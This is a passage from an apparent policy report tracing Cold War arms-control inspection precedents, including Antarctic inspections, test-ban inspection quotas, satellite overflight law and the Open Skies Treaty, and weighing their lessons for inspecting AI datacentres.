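The right to inspect belongs to governments, with no international agency in between. The article's first paragraph, reproduced in the British *Antarctic Treaty Act 1967* (1967), gives it to the parties entitled to take part in the treaty's regular meetings, which are the original signatories and later members that do substantial research in Antarctica. They choose their own inspectors and need no permission for a particular visit. They must also tell each other in advance about their expeditions and stations, so inspectors can compare what they find with what was declared.

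The terms of the Antarctic Treaty probably explain much of why the Soviet Union accepted inspection in Antarctica but refused it at home, though this is an inference. Soviet stations there were research outposts thousands of miles from any Soviet factory or missile, so an American inspector could learn almost nothing from them about how to fight the Soviet Union. The treaty also banned military bases, weapons tests and nuclear explosions in Antarctica, and Soviet inspectors could check that the Americans were complying. It set aside other countries' territorial claims, some of which covered land where Soviet scientists were working.

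Antarctic Treaty members began inspecting each other's stations in 1963. American inspectors visited Soviet stations the following year, and there have been dozens of inspections since. The treaty's access clause has stayed in force through the collapse of the Soviet Union and several periods of bad relations. This is good evidence that early consent to inspection can last, but that consent has never been under much pressure, because no country has built anything in Antarctica that it badly needs to hide from the others.

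### The test-ban talks

A nuclear test in the atmosphere scatters radioactive debris that other countries can collect from the air. An underground test may be detectable abroad only as a tremor, and natural tremors are common. In the summer of 1958, scientists from both blocs met in Geneva to work out how to police a complete ban on testing. They recommended a worldwide network of 160 to 170 land stations and about ten ships, with visits to the sites of tremors that could not be identified from instrument readings.

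The scientists had a sound method for telling explosions from earthquakes when the signal was strong. An explosion pushes rock outward in all directions, so every seismograph first records a push. In an earthquake, two masses of rock slip past each other, so some seismographs first record a push and others a pull. When the tremor is weak, background noise hides that first movement, and readings from a distant station cannot show which kind it was. The scientists thought their network could identify most explosions down to about five kilotons, roughly a third the size of the Hiroshima bomb. American tests later that year suggested this was optimistic. According to an official paper from the Eisenhower Library, published by the advocacy group ICAAD, a ban under the Geneva system would lack adequate safeguards against small underground explosions.

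That left the visits. By the time of this paper, American officials were broadly content with the Soviet criteria for which tremors would qualify for one. They objected to the Soviet demand for a fixed yearly quota, chosen by "a purely political decision", and wanted a number that followed from scientific facts and the performance of the instruments. Each position makes sense in terms of exposure. A fixed quota told Soviet leaders in advance how many foreign teams they would have to admit. A number that depended on seismology could rise with every bad year for earthquakes or every discouraging study. (The Americans were in no hurry to name a figure themselves. A 1960 briefing for Eisenhower, also from ICAAD, has him say that he wanted inspections of the smaller tremors but was not prepared to give a number.)

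The figures then changed as follows. Time's *Test Ban Chronology* covers the first Soviet offer and its withdrawal. The source for late 1962 is a letter from Kennedy to Khrushchev, and the source for the final withdrawal is an American telegram from Moscow in the Office of the Historian's *338. Editorial Note*.

| Date | American figure per year | Soviet figure per year | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
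| August 1960 | 20 | 3 | Time |
| November 1961 | 12–20 | None | Time; Kennedy |
| December 1962 | 8–10 | 2 or 3 | Kennedy |
| February 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 | Time |
| July 1963 | Treaty without inspection | None | Office of the Historian |

This report takes the American figure of seven from press reports. *Towards a Test Ban*, a March 1963 article in The Harvard Crimson, gives the same figure but puts the earlier American demand at 10 to 12. Kennedy's letter, which is the better source, puts that demand at 12 to 20.

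The United States made nearly all of the concessions on the number of inspections. The Soviet Union offered three in 1960 and never went higher. American demands fell partly because seismology improved. Research that Kennedy's advisers reviewed in July 1962 suggested that the Soviet Union had fewer earthquakes that could be mistaken for nuclear tests than they had believed. Better instruments reduced the intrusion that a deal required, as advocates of developing the technology first would expect, but not to a level that Khrushchev would accept.

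There was also a misunderstanding about how many inspections the United States would accept. Khrushchev believed that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had told a Soviet official that two to four would be enough, and he presented his own offer as meeting the American position. Kennedy replied that Dean had mentioned only eight to ten, and admitted that he did not fully understand why the matter was so difficult for Khrushchev. The Office of the Historian's *258. Editorial Note* lists ten meetings, beginning on 14 January 1963, which failed to resolve the difference.

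A rough calculation shows how much difference there was between seven visits a year and three. Suppose that the instruments left 50 Soviet tremors a year unexplained, including any secret tests, and that inspectors chose sites at random and always recognised a test site. Seven visits would give them a 14% chance of catching a single secret test, and three visits a 6% chance. But a weapons programme usually needs more than one test. If there were five in a year, seven visits would catch at least one about 55% of the time, and three visits about 28%. Inspectors with good seismic clues would have done better than if they had chosen sites at random. Understandably, officials within Kennedy's administration disagreed about the number of visits, as the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII* reports.

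The Soviet Union's stated objection to inspection was espionage. When it withdrew its first offer in November 1961, it said the West wanted inspections only to send in "NATO spies". On 15 July 1963 Khrushchev told the American and British envoys in Moscow, Averell Harriman and Lord Hailsham, that he would permit no inspection. Harriman reported that there was "obviously no use arguing point". The envoys said their governments would prefer a complete test ban but would settle for one covering three environments, without inspection.

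The treaty that followed in August banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, all of which each side could monitor from outside the other's territory. Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, had offered to ban atmospheric tests in September 1961, according to an official chronology published by ICAAD. The argument over inspections therefore ended in a treaty close to one the two sides could have agreed then. Underground testing continued in the Soviet Union until 1990 and in the United States until 1992.

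The timing argument implies that Kennedy should have accepted the three inspections, but doing so might not have secured a lasting right to inspect. A treaty would have put foreign inspectors on Soviet soil in 1963, and later negotiators could have tried to raise the number. But the Senate might well have refused to ratify it, and the offer was unreliable, since Khrushchev's government withdrew it twice in twenty months, before any inspector had arrived. A ratified treaty might have been harder to abandon than an offer, but the record contains no evidence that it would have survived the first inspection of a sensitive site.

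The Antarctic Treaty makes the Soviet refusal easier to interpret. In December 1959 Khrushchev's government agreed to unlimited inspection visits in Antarctica, but eight months later it offered only three a year on Soviet territory. The leader and the rival were the same both times, so neither explains the difference. The Soviet government clearly didn't object to inspection itself, but an inspector might see much more in the Soviet Union than in Antarctica. In these three cases, acting early helped in Antarctica, where the hosts had little to protect, but it was not enough for atomic energy or underground tests, where they already had a great deal to protect.

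## How satellite overflight came to be accepted, 1954–1972

Governments could agree to the 1963 test ban without inspectors because they could monitor most kinds of nuclear test from outside each other's territory. Satellites later let them count missiles the same way, and in 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in writing not to interfere with each other's monitoring. American officials had begun seeking acceptance for satellite overflight in 1955, two years before the first satellite reached orbit and five years before one returned photographs of the Soviet Union. This is the best historical example of a government seeking acceptance for a kind of monitoring before it had the equipment.

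### A scientific satellite to test the law

President Eisenhower feared a surprise nuclear attack and knew little about the Soviet forces that might carry one out. In March 1954 he asked a group of scientists to work on the problem. Hall's *Origins of U.S. Space Policy* describes the panel they formed, now usually called the Technological Capabilities Panel, which worked from August 1954 to January 1955 under James Killian, the president of MIT. Its members proposed observing the Soviet Union by plane and by satellite. They backed the U-2, a spy plane that would fly above the reach of Soviet fighters, but kept this advice out of their main report. They also proposed launching a small scientific satellite as soon as possible, to establish "freedom of space" in international law before military satellites followed.

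The Paris and Chicago conventions on aviation gave each state sovereignty over the air above its territory, but nobody had settled where the air ended. A foreign plane that photographed Moscow without permission was plainly trespassing, but a satellite might not be. Governments' reactions to the first satellite would help decide the matter, and few governments were likely to complain about a small one that measured the upper atmosphere.

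Donald Quarles, an assistant secretary of defence, turned the proposal into a policy paper, NSC 5520, dated 20 May 1955. It survives alongside the National Security Council's *Implications of the Soviet Earth Satellite for U.S. Security* (1957), a memorandum written a week after Sputnik. The plan called for a satellite of 5 to 10 pounds, costing about $20 million, that would "provide a test" of freedom of space. Officials had found nothing in international law to prevent the launch. They wanted to make it part of the International Geophysical Year, a worldwide programme of earth science planned for July 1957 to December 1958, but only on terms that did not imply that the satellite needed other countries' consent to pass over them.

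Eisenhower approved the plan on 27 May. The White House announcement, *Statement by James C. Hagerty, The White House, July 29, 1955*, presented the satellite as a contribution to science that would benefit researchers of all nations. According to Hall, the administration avoided hinting at the other purpose.

To protect the precedent, the Eisenhower administration held back the air force. In November 1956 Quarles, who was now air force secretary, forbade officers to build even a mock-up of a military satellite without his permission, because a scientific satellite had to reach orbit first. General Bernard Schriever, who ran the air force's missile programme, recalled that after he gave a speech in February 1957 the Pentagon told him to stop using the word "space". Quarles also ordered the air force to stop considering putting nuclear weapons on satellites, although generals objected that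 the Soviet Union might do so. These restrictions and tight budgets slowed a reconnaissance system that Eisenhower badly wanted.

### How much did overflight count in 1955?

In the mid-1980s, the historians Walter McDougall and Stephen Ambrose had to infer the scientific satellite's hidden purpose from a censored copy of NSC 5520. Later releases confirmed it, as the historian Dwayne Day describes in The Space Review's *Tinker, tailor, satellite, spy*. The full text of NSC 5520 justified the satellite partly by "intelligence purposes", and the panel's chapter on intelligence, which the government withheld until the late 1990s, recommended both reconnaissance satellites and freedom of space. Day credits the idea to Richard Bissell, the CIA official who managed the U-2, whereas Hall calls Quarles the architect of the policy.

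Historians, including Day and Kenneth Osgood, still disagree about how much this purpose contributed to the decision. NSC 5520 listed other benefits. The first country to launch a satellite would gain prestige, and the satellite's gradual fall would help missile designers learn about the thin air at high altitudes. Scientists outside government had asked for a satellite for their own reasons. Killian himself considered the military satellite a "peripheral project" and did not support it until after Sputnik.

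Another disputed piece of evidence is the choice of the navy's Vanguard rocket over an army proposal from Wernher von Braun's team. Michael Neufeld, a biographer of von Braun, found that the selection committee's decision was decided by a single vote, cast for unknown reasons. He found no clear sign of bias against the army, and the navy had offered a better satellite and tracking system. The choice is therefore weak evidence of how much officials cared about the legal precedent.

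The documents clearly show that senior officials wanted to set a precedent for satellite overflight. They could pursue it at little extra cost because scientists and propagandists wanted the same satellite. A government hoping to set a precedent for inspecting AI would probably also need a project that people wanted for other reasons, since the precedent alone might not justify the cost.

### Sputnik and the U-2

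The Soviet Union launched Sputnik on 4 October 1957. It passed over dozens of countries without their permission, and none protested. Four days later Quarles told Eisenhower that the Russians had "done us a good turn, unintentionally" by establishing freedom of international space. Eisenhower then asked about a reconnaissance satellite. According to the Eisenhower Foundation, Quarles also told the Cabinet that the Soviet Union, having flown over other countries, would find it harder to object to satellites above its own territory.

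The first American satellites, in early 1958, met no protest either. In 1959 a United Nations committee accepted that spacecraft could pass over any country, at least for "peaceful uses". So the plan of 1955 succeeded, but mainly through a Soviet launch that its authors did not control. If an American satellite had gone first, Moscow would have been free to call it an intrusion. (American officials had considered that the Soviet Union might win the race and had a statement ready, but there is no sign that they were counting on it to settle the law for them.)

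Governments had accepted that satellites could pass overhead, but they had not said whether satellites could take photographs or agreed on what "peaceful" meant. Quarles tried to settle the question of photography by offering equal treatment. In May 1958 he told a committee of the House of Representatives that the United States would have no grounds to object if Soviet satellites observed American territory. The United States did not give up much by offering this, since a foreign government could already learn a great deal about the country from its newspapers and public records.

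Balloons and aircraft were received very differently from satellites. In January 1956 the US Air Force began releasing balloons with automatic cameras from Western Europe to drift across the Soviet Union. It launched 516 in four weeks and recovered the cameras from 44. After strong Soviet protests, Eisenhower cancelled the programme in early February. The U-2 began flying over Soviet territory that summer at more than 70,000 feet, when no known fighter could operate above 50,000. Soviet diplomats protested privately. Eisenhower himself considered the flights a grave violation of sovereignty and approved each one personally.

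On 1 May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down a U-2 deep inside its territory and captured the pilot, Francis Gary Powers. Khrushchev used the incident to break up a summit in Paris, and the United States stopped flying over the Soviet Union. Four years of flights had not established a right to continue them. The Soviet Union had objected throughout, and the rule against entering another state's airspace was too clear for the United States to claim the flights were lawful.

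In August 1960 an American satellite returned film that covered more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights combined. The Soviet Union could not yet shoot a satellite down and had no settled legal rule to invoke against one. It is impossible to tell from this history whether the technical limit or the legal gap protected the early satellites more.

### The campaign against "espionage" from space

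Under the old doctrine that a state's sovereignty extends upward without limit, Sputnik had violated the sovereignty of every country it crossed. A paper in the files of the NRO, the agency that runs American spy satellites, describes how Soviet lawyers searched for a new theory that would permit sputniks but still forbid spying from space.

Soviet delegates shifted the argument from the satellite's position to what it observed. They argued that a secret guarded by a sovereign state remained protected, whatever the height or instrument from which a foreigner looked at it. In *Reconnaissance Satellites*, a 1967 legal study, Soraghan points out that this theory suited a closed society well, because Western governments were unlikely to want the same protection and so nobody would use the theory against Moscow. But Soraghan did not expect international law to accept it, because Western governments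 disliked it so much. The theory would also have let Moscow decide alone what others could lawfully see.

Khrushchev objected on more practical grounds that the locations of missile bases were useful only to a country that planned to destroy them in a first strike. His concern about what satellites would expose was reasonable, since American photographs did help to select targets. Soraghan answered that the victim of an attack would also need to find the attacker's remaining missiles, and that a government that could count its rival's weapons would not have to build extra ones in case its guesses were too low. The same photograph could help plan a first strike or serve these other purposes, so a rule based on purpose could not have separated acceptable photographs from unacceptable ones.

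The Soviet Union was enthusiastic about satellites in general. In March 1962 the Soviet delegate Morozov praised the benefits of weather satellites and offered to share data (United Nations, *Verbatim Record of the Third Meeting*, 1962). But at talks in Geneva soon afterwards, the Soviet Union proposed a declaration that would ban reconnaissance from space. It also wanted to exempt spy satellites from any duty to return spacecraft that landed in another country by accident. Later that year, according to a United Nations record, a delegate to a General Assembly committee called the American satellites "alarming" and complained that the United States had tried to keep them secret. Communist governments supported the Soviet position, Western governments opposed it, and neutral governments took no side.

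American officials were not confident that other countries would accept satellite reconnaissance. The CIA's *Draft Report on Satellite Reconnaissance Programs*, apparently from mid-1962, judged it unlikely that the United Nations would affirm a right to conduct reconnaissance from space. Japan was hesitating to help with NASA tracking stations in case they had a military use, and groups in Nigeria and Zanzibar had raised similar worries. Because the programme was secret, American diplomats also couldn't tell their allies why apparently minor clauses mattered so much.

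On 10 July, President Kennedy's National Security Council (1962) decided that American officials should avoid any position implying that reconnaissance from space was illegitimate. In public, they should prefer words such as "observation" and "photographic" to "reconnaissance". They should also study whether the government could publish some maps, or occasionally call its weather satellites "photographic", to make the public more used to observation from space. Diplomats would brief selected allies and neutrals orally, stressing that the United States would continue its reconnaissance whatever other countries said.

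The Council also wanted to spread the idea that interfering with any country's spacecraft in peacetime was unlawful, so it told officials to draw no attention to American work on anti-satellite weapons. The aim, according to the CIA draft, was to make the Soviet Union "pay a political price" if it attacked a satellite. The draft argued against launching satellites in complete secrecy, because that would undermine the claim that they were legitimate and break with the practice of registering launches at the United Nations, which the United States had promoted. It also pointed out that the Soviet cosmonaut Gherman Titov had observed the earth from orbit in 1961, and that the United States regarded this as peaceful.

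The same policy strictly limited what others could learn about American satellites. The United States would not declare the purpose or equipment of every satellite, announce every launch in advance, or allow inspections before launch, except under specific disarmament agreements. It continued to offer inspection of all launches as part of a general disarmament treaty, to check that no satellite carried weapons of mass destruction. But the CIA and the Defense Department opposed offering a separate ban on such weapons in orbit, partly because it could endanger the reconnaissance programme, since inspectors looking for weapons might find cameras.

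The United States wanted to observe other countries' territory but was unwilling to show its own most sensitive equipment. American officials had good reasons for these limits, but they were much like the reasons Soviet officials gave for keeping inspectors out of the Soviet Union.

### Why Moscow stopped objecting

In the spring of 1963 the lawyer Howard Taubenfeld told an American seminar that the law on surveillance from space still had to be made. His paper was published that October in Air & Space Forces Magazine as *Surveillance from Space*. In May the Soviet delegate was still insisting that espionage was inadmissible in any environment, and in a September article the Soviet jurist Korovin repeated that it was illegal. Soraghan found no such claims after that. In December the General Assembly unanimously adopted a declaration on space that did not mention reconnaissance, and in 1964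 the Soviet Union left its explicit exception for spy satellites out of a new draft on the return of spacecraft.

The usual explanation for the change is that the Soviet Union had acquired spy satellites. Soraghan's figures fit this explanation. The Soviet Union launched three satellites reportedly used for reconnaissance in 1962, eight in 1963 and thirteen in 1964, and by March 1966 it had completed at least 47 such flights. Shortly before he lost power in October 1964, Khrushchev boasted that Soviet satellites were constantly photographing American military sites. By then, a ban would have deprived the Soviet Union of intelligence from satellites it was using every few weeks.

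This explanation doesn't fully fit the timing, because Soviet delegates went on demanding a ban for about a year after the first of these flights. Soviet leaders may have waited until the satellites had proved useful, or the diplomats may have kept to old instructions. Relations had also improved by the autumn of 1963. The two governments had just signed the test-ban treaty, which each would check from outside the other's territory, and a campaign against observation from outside would have been hard to reconcile with it. Soraghan, who relied on public statements and reports of launches, called the Soviet motives unknown and suggested another possibility, that the Soviet government was preparing a legal case for its own military activities in space.

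Soviet self-interest is still the most convincing explanation, because it also accounts for why the objection never seriously returned. There is little evidence that American word choices changed any minds in Moscow, though they may have helped modestly by keeping American officials from saying anything the Soviet Union could later quote against them and by giving neutral governments no reason to join the campaign.

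If so, the second premise of the timing argument, that resistance grows with a technology's value, fits this case poorly. Soviet resistance was strongest when American satellites were already working and Soviet ones had barely started. It faded as satellites became more valuable to both countries. Soviet resistance seems to have depended on whether the Soviet Union shared in the benefit.

The Soviet Union never formally accepted that reconnaissance was lawful. Soviet writers kept calling it espionage but no longer said that it broke international law. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 declared space free for all states to use, but did not mention reconnaissance. It reserved the moon and other celestial bodies for peaceful purposes but placed no such general restriction on orbits around the earth. Argentina and the United Arab Republic wanted a broader rule, but both superpowers refused. Soraghan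 thought the superpowers were avoiding an argument over activities both were already carrying out.

### National technical means in the 1972 treaties

By the mid-1960s the cameras were good enough for arms control. The smallest detail that a camera can pick out on the ground is roughly

g = h / (f × R)

where h is the satellite's height, f is the focal length of the lens, and R is the number of lines that the film can separate in each millimetre. With ordinary film of 40 lines per millimetre and a height 800,000 times the focal length, g is 20 metres. A lower orbit and a longer lens could reduce the ratio to 100,000, and g to 2.5 metres. Experts at a 1958 conference on surprise attack had concluded that an observer could find a missile launch pad with a resolution of 23 to 30 metres but would need 1.5 to 3 metres to identify the weapons. Soraghan's estimates suggest that American satellites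 could do both, using one type to search and another to look more closely.

On 26 May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the two main agreements from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defences against missiles, and an interim agreement froze the number of missile launchers. Article XII of the ABM Treaty and Article V of the interim agreement contain the same rules on verification. Each party would use its own "national technical means" in a way consistent with international law. Each promised not to interfere with the other's means and not to impede verification through deliberate concealment.

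The ban on concealment went further than anything before it in the history of overflight. Until then the Soviet Union had tolerated being watched but remained free to hide whatever it could. Now it had to leave the things limited by the treaties open to view. Neither side had to change its existing construction methods, however, so a shipyard that already built submarines under a roof could continue to do so.

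The treaties never defined national technical means or mentioned satellites. The American government did not publicly confirm that it photographed the earth from space until President Carter said so in a 1978 speech. This vagueness helped because each side could promise to protect the other's satellites without describing its own. Governments can evidently accept a monitoring method in law without being open about it.

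The two agreements protected only the monitoring used to check compliance with them, and they did not prohibit anti-satellite weapons, which the Soviet Union had been testing since 1968. But acceptance of satellite overflight outlasted the treaties. The interim agreement expired in 1977 and the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, yet neither Russia nor the United States began attacking the other's reconnaissance satellites as a result. This is good evidence that a practice can survive the loss of its legal basis when both sides depend on it.

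Satellites also gave governments a reason to postpone inspection on the ground. The United States demanded inspectors in the missile talks of 1964 but had dropped that demand by the early 1970s, once it could count launchers without them. Acceptance of overflight made inspectors less necessary for some years, so it did not quickly lead governments to accept them.

### Does the comparison hold for datacentres?

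The United States could send a satellite over the Soviet Union without anyone's consent, and each month without a complaint strengthened its position. A government that wanted to stop the satellite had to attack another country's property. Inspectors can't enter a datacentre unless someone lets them in, so a government can keep them out by doing nothing, and a lack of complaints doesn't help them. Establishing a right by exercising it until others accept it, as the United States did in space, would therefore fail for datacentre inspections, however early anyone tried it.

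Satellites also exposed less than inspectors in a datacentre would. They could show a silo from above but not the design of the missile inside. The 1960s precedent directly supports only photographing datacentres from space.

The American refusal to allow inspections before launch, except under specific disarmament agreements, is a closer parallel to AI inspection. The United States would have been the host, and inspectors would have needed access to new and valuable equipment. The American position suggests that a leading AI power might reject a general right of inspection but still accept visits under a particular treaty whose benefits it could see.

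On-chip reporting falls somewhere between the two cases. An exporting country could require it before a chip is sold and receive the reports without entering the buyer's territory. But the buyer could refuse the chip, block its signals or make its own chips. A buyer that regarded the reports as spying would have much better means of stopping them than the Soviet Union had of stopping satellites in 1960.

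Some of the American approach could still be useful. Governments that may one day want inspections can avoid declaring now that any foreign examination of a datacentre is espionage, since a rival could quote that back to them. They can also offer to accept whatever they ask of others, as Quarles did in 1958. That offer was easy to make because the United States, as an open society, had less to lose from being photographed from above. American AI companies guard their datacentres closely, so the United States would give up far more by making the same offer today.

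## Open Skies, from refusal in 1955 to withdrawal in 2020

On 21 July 1955, at a Geneva summit with the leaders of the Soviet Union, Britain and France, President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other photograph their territory from aircraft. Unlike the scientific satellite that the White House announced eight days later, these flights required Soviet consent. The two countries would first give each other "a complete blueprint" of their military establishments. Each would then provide facilities from which the other could take as many aerial photographs as it liked. Soviet leaders refused. A similar treaty followed in 1992, but both Russia and the United States have since left it.

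### The offer of 1955

The idea came from a panel of experts that Nelson Rockefeller, an adviser to Eisenhower, had assembled in June at a marine base in Quantico, Virginia. *Open Skies* (Boulden, 1990) reports that the panel thought the United States was ahead in most kinds of military power but might lose that lead within five years. It wanted a proposal to test whether Soviet leaders were serious about disarmament. If they refused, the United States could spend heavily to stay ahead. The panel recommended starting mutual inspection before limiting arms, so that governments could learn what kind of control was feasible. This recommendation goes further than the timing argument, since inspectors would start work before there were any limits to verify.

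The Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, said in the meeting that the proposal seemed to have merit, but at the buffet afterwards Khrushchev told Eisenhower that he disagreed. The American diplomat Bohlen recorded the reaction as "100 percent negative" in *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva*. Khrushchev called the plan little more than a way of acquiring intelligence, and complained that it would leave armaments as they were.

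Equal rights would have favored the United States, as with Quarles's later offer on satellites. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) concludes that the Soviet Union would have given up more useful military information than it gained. Bulganin gave the Supreme Soviet a different reason for the refusal in August, saying that both countries were so vast that either could hide anything from a camera. His objection is hard to reconcile with Khrushchev's, since photographs that missed everything important would have been little use to spies.

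Historians disagree about whether Eisenhower meant the offer seriously. In *Eisenhower's disarmament dilemma*, David Tal argues that Eisenhower saw the closed Soviet system, rather than nuclear weapons, as the real threat to peace, which would make opening it worthwhile in itself. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 256th Meeting of the National Security Council*, written a week after the offer, records Eisenhower telling the meeting that he had looked Khrushchev in the eye and said, "Take me up on my proposal." He had also offered to accept a Soviet plan for ground inspectors in exchange. The secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, urged his colleagues not to treat the offer as a propaganda stunt. The meeting was secret, so neither man was speaking for the public's benefit.

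Others thought from the start that the proposal was propaganda. James Reston of The New York Times wrote that Eisenhower had "joined the propaganda parade with a vengeance", in a comment reprinted in Time's *Ike's Proposal*. The historian Marc Trachtenberg, in *U.S. Arms Control Policy under Eisenhower*, argues that American officials knew the plan was one-sided and assumed that the Soviet Union would probably refuse. He quotes Eisenhower as saying that the flights "would undoubtedly benefit us more than the Russians". General LeMay, who commanded the American nuclear bombers, said he could mount a surprise attack no matter how many flights there were. But some of the records Trachtenberg cites date from 1957 and 1960, after the Soviet Union had refused.

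Eisenhower could have wanted the flights and still expected a refusal, because either answer would help him. Dulles, the last senior adviser to agree, did so because he thought the proposal had drama and substance and carried no risk for the United States. The offer is therefore weak evidence that American leaders would have accepted inspections that burdened them as much as they burdened the other side.

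The Soviet refusal was also less complete than it first appeared. In November 1956 Bulganin said his government would consider aerial photography in a European zone extending 800 kilometres either side of the line between NATO and the Warsaw Pact. The following April, Soviet negotiators proposed a second zone, in the Far East and North America, covering about 7.1 million square kilometres of each superpower's territory. The two sides then argued over boundaries. The Soviet Union complained that the American version of the European zone covered too much of the Warsaw Pact and too little of NATO, while the United States thought the Soviet version would entrench the division of Germany.

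In August 1957 the Western powers offered to open all of the United States and Canada to inspection in return for all of the Soviet Union, or to open only the Arctic, but tied both options to a zone in Europe. Moscow replied that photographs of the empty Arctic would be useless and that the real purpose was to prepare for war. In May 1958 it vetoed an Arctic zone that the ten other members of the Security Council supported. Western governments could also be reluctant. According to *From the Open Skies proposal of 1955 to the Norstad Plan 1960* (Tal, 2008), West Germany and France stopped a later American plan for zones in central Europe and the Arctic.

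### Revival and negotiation

By 1989 the superpowers had been photographing each other from space for more than 25 years. On 12 May President George H. W. Bush revived Eisenhower's proposal and extended it to both sides' allies. Boulden thinks Bush needed to regain the initiative from the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, whose concessions had made American policy look passive. Masters reports in *Open Skies* that Bush later gave a reason much like Eisenhower's. Bush believed the Soviets would learn little about a country as open as the United States, while "we had much to learn about the Soviet Union".

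Talks between NATO and the Warsaw Pact opened in Ottawa in February 1990. NATO wanted to allow flights over any place, carrying any sensor that the host could examine. Soviet negotiators wanted fewer flights, primitive sensors and some areas off limits, and insisted that only Soviet planes fly over Soviet territory. Their Warsaw Pact allies were more willing to compromise. A second round in Budapest ended in May without agreement, and Boulden, writing that year, judged that Open Skies had become a low priority for both superpowers. Governments signed the treaty on 24 March 1992, with Russia signing in place of the Soviet Union, which had dissolved.

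The dispute over sensors ended in a compromise that *Making a Better Treaty on Open Skies* (Jones, 2021) traces to the Czech ambassador at Ottawa. Countries could use only sensors that every party could buy commercially, so richer members gained no technical advantage. The negotiators then set the cameras' resolution at the level needed to tell a tank from a truck.

### How the flights worked

The Government of Canada's *Treaty On Open Skies* (2002) reproduces the rules. Each party had a passive quota, the number of flights it had to accept each year, and an active quota, the number it could make. Its active quota could not exceed its passive quota. Any party could claim as many flights over another as that party was entitled to make over it, but no party could take more than half of another's passive quota.

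Russia and Belarus formed a group with a joint passive quota of 42, the same as the United States. In the early years a host had to accept only 75% of its quota, rounded down, which for 42 is 31. The Federation of American Scientists' *Quotas and Maximum Flight Distances* contains the first distribution, in which other parties claimed 28 of those 31 flights:

| Country or group | Its flights over Russia and Belarus | Russian and Belarusian flights over it |
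|---|---|---|
| United States | 8 | 4 |
| Britain | 3 | 3 |
| France | 3 | 3 |
| Germany | 3 | 3 |
| Canada | 2 | 2 |
| Italy | 2 | 2 |
| Norway | 2 | 2 |
| Turkey | 2 | 2 |
| Benelux | 1 | 2 |
| Denmark | 1 | 2 |
| Poland | 1 | 0 |
| Greece | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **28** | **26** |

The totals are close, although the United States had eight flights over Russia and Belarus and they had four over the United States. Under the rule on equal numbers, Russia could have claimed eight flights over the United States, but 22 of the 26 flights that Russia and Belarus had were over Canada and European members of NATO.

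If an American team notified Moscow at noon on a Monday, it could arrive at noon on Thursday, after the required 72 hours. The team would then submit its route, and the Russians would have four hours to accept it or propose changes, for reasons such as bad weather or a breach of the treaty's rules. They could not exclude military sites. The flight could start 24 hours after the team submitted the route, at noon on Friday at the earliest, and had to finish by noon the following Monday. The hosts would have at least four days' warning of the flight and one day's warning of its route, which was enough time to postpone an exercise but not to hide an airfield.

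The treaty limited still and video cameras to a resolution no finer than 30 centimetres, infrared scanners to 50 centimetres and radar to three metres. Other parties could examine each type of aircraft and its sensors, on the ground and in flight, before certifying it for use. The host country could inspect the plane again before a mission or insist on supplying its own. If the visitors brought their plane, the host could normally put two monitors and an interpreter on board, plus another monitor at each sensor control station. The crew could not transmit images during the flight, and both sides watched as the film went into sealed containers. The host received a copy, and every other party could buy one.

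These rules come close to managed access. Members could approve better sensors by consensus without ratifying a new treaty, so the right to fly was not tied to the camera technology available in 1992.

### Use and decline

The US Senate approved the treaty without an opposing vote, according to the Arms Control Association's *Open Skies Treaty*, and the United States ratified it in 1993. Russia waited until November 2001, and the treaty came into force on 1 January 2002. By early October 2019 its members had made 1,500 flights, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty* (2020). Michaelsen's *An Assessment of the Open Skies Treaty* (2020) counts about 500 by the United States and its allies over Russia, including 16 in 2019. Countries did not always use their full quotas. The Arms Control Association's *The Open Skies Treaty at a Glance* notes that the United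 States made only 13 flights in 2009, 12 of them over Russia.

Two disputes about Russian territory gradually weakened the arrangement. In 2014 a Polish flight crisscrossed Kaliningrad, a small Russian region on the Baltic, and disrupted civilian air traffic. Russia then limited flights there to 500 kilometres. The United States retaliated by restricting Russian flights over Hawaii and closing two air bases to Russian missions.

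The other dispute arose from a rule that kept planes at least ten kilometres from the border of any country outside the treaty. Russia had recognised two breakaway regions of Georgia, South Ossetia and Abkhazia, as independent countries, so it barred flights near its borders with them. Most governments regard both regions as part of Georgia, which belongs to the treaty, and accepting the restriction would have implied that they were not. Georgia responded by refusing Russian flights.

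There were no regular flights in 2018, and accounts differ on why. Jones and the Berlin research group BITS (2018) point to Georgia, which blocked the yearly distribution of quotas because it included a Russian flight over Georgian territory. The Congressional Research Service points to the United States, which was refusing to approve Russia's new digital cameras. Both could have caused delays, because the treaty's commission works by consensus. Members could modernise the sensors without a new treaty, but any one of them could block the change.

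In May 2020 the US secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, announced that the United States would leave the treaty. He accused Russia of denying flights whenever it liked and of using its own flights to find targets among American infrastructure. Jones replies that American negotiators had insisted, over Soviet objections, that planes be free to photograph anything. He also notes that Russia had allowed a 505-kilometre flight over Kaliningrad that February, so the dispute there may have been ending. Jones, an open critic of the Trump administration, attributes the withdrawal mostly to the administration's dislike of multilateral agreements, but American officials had objected to the Russian restrictions for years before Trump took office.

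The US withdrawal took effect on 22 November 2020. Russia then asked the remaining members to promise not to share their images with Washington, and they declined to give assurances beyond those in the treaty. In June 2021, President Putin signed a law to withdraw Russia from the treaty (Isachenkov, 2021, *Putin confirms Russian exit from Open Skies Treaty*). Russia left on 18 December 2021 (Government of Canada, *Treaty on Open Skies, Helsinki, 24 March 1992*), about two months before its full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

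The treaty remains in force. According to the OSCE's *Open Skies Consultative Commission*, it has 32 parties, whose representatives meet monthly in Vienna and still review the flight quotas each year. But 28 of the 32 belong to NATO, and the treaty no longer gives them any right to fly over Russia.

### Did the offer of 1955 prepare the ground?

Bush cited Eisenhower's proposal when he revived it, and some of the design survived. The American plan of August 1955 already called for each country to use its own aircraft with a representative of the host country on board. Canada had endorsed the idea in 1955 and offered its own territory for inspection in 1958. It hosted the first talks in 1990 and made a trial flight over Hungary.

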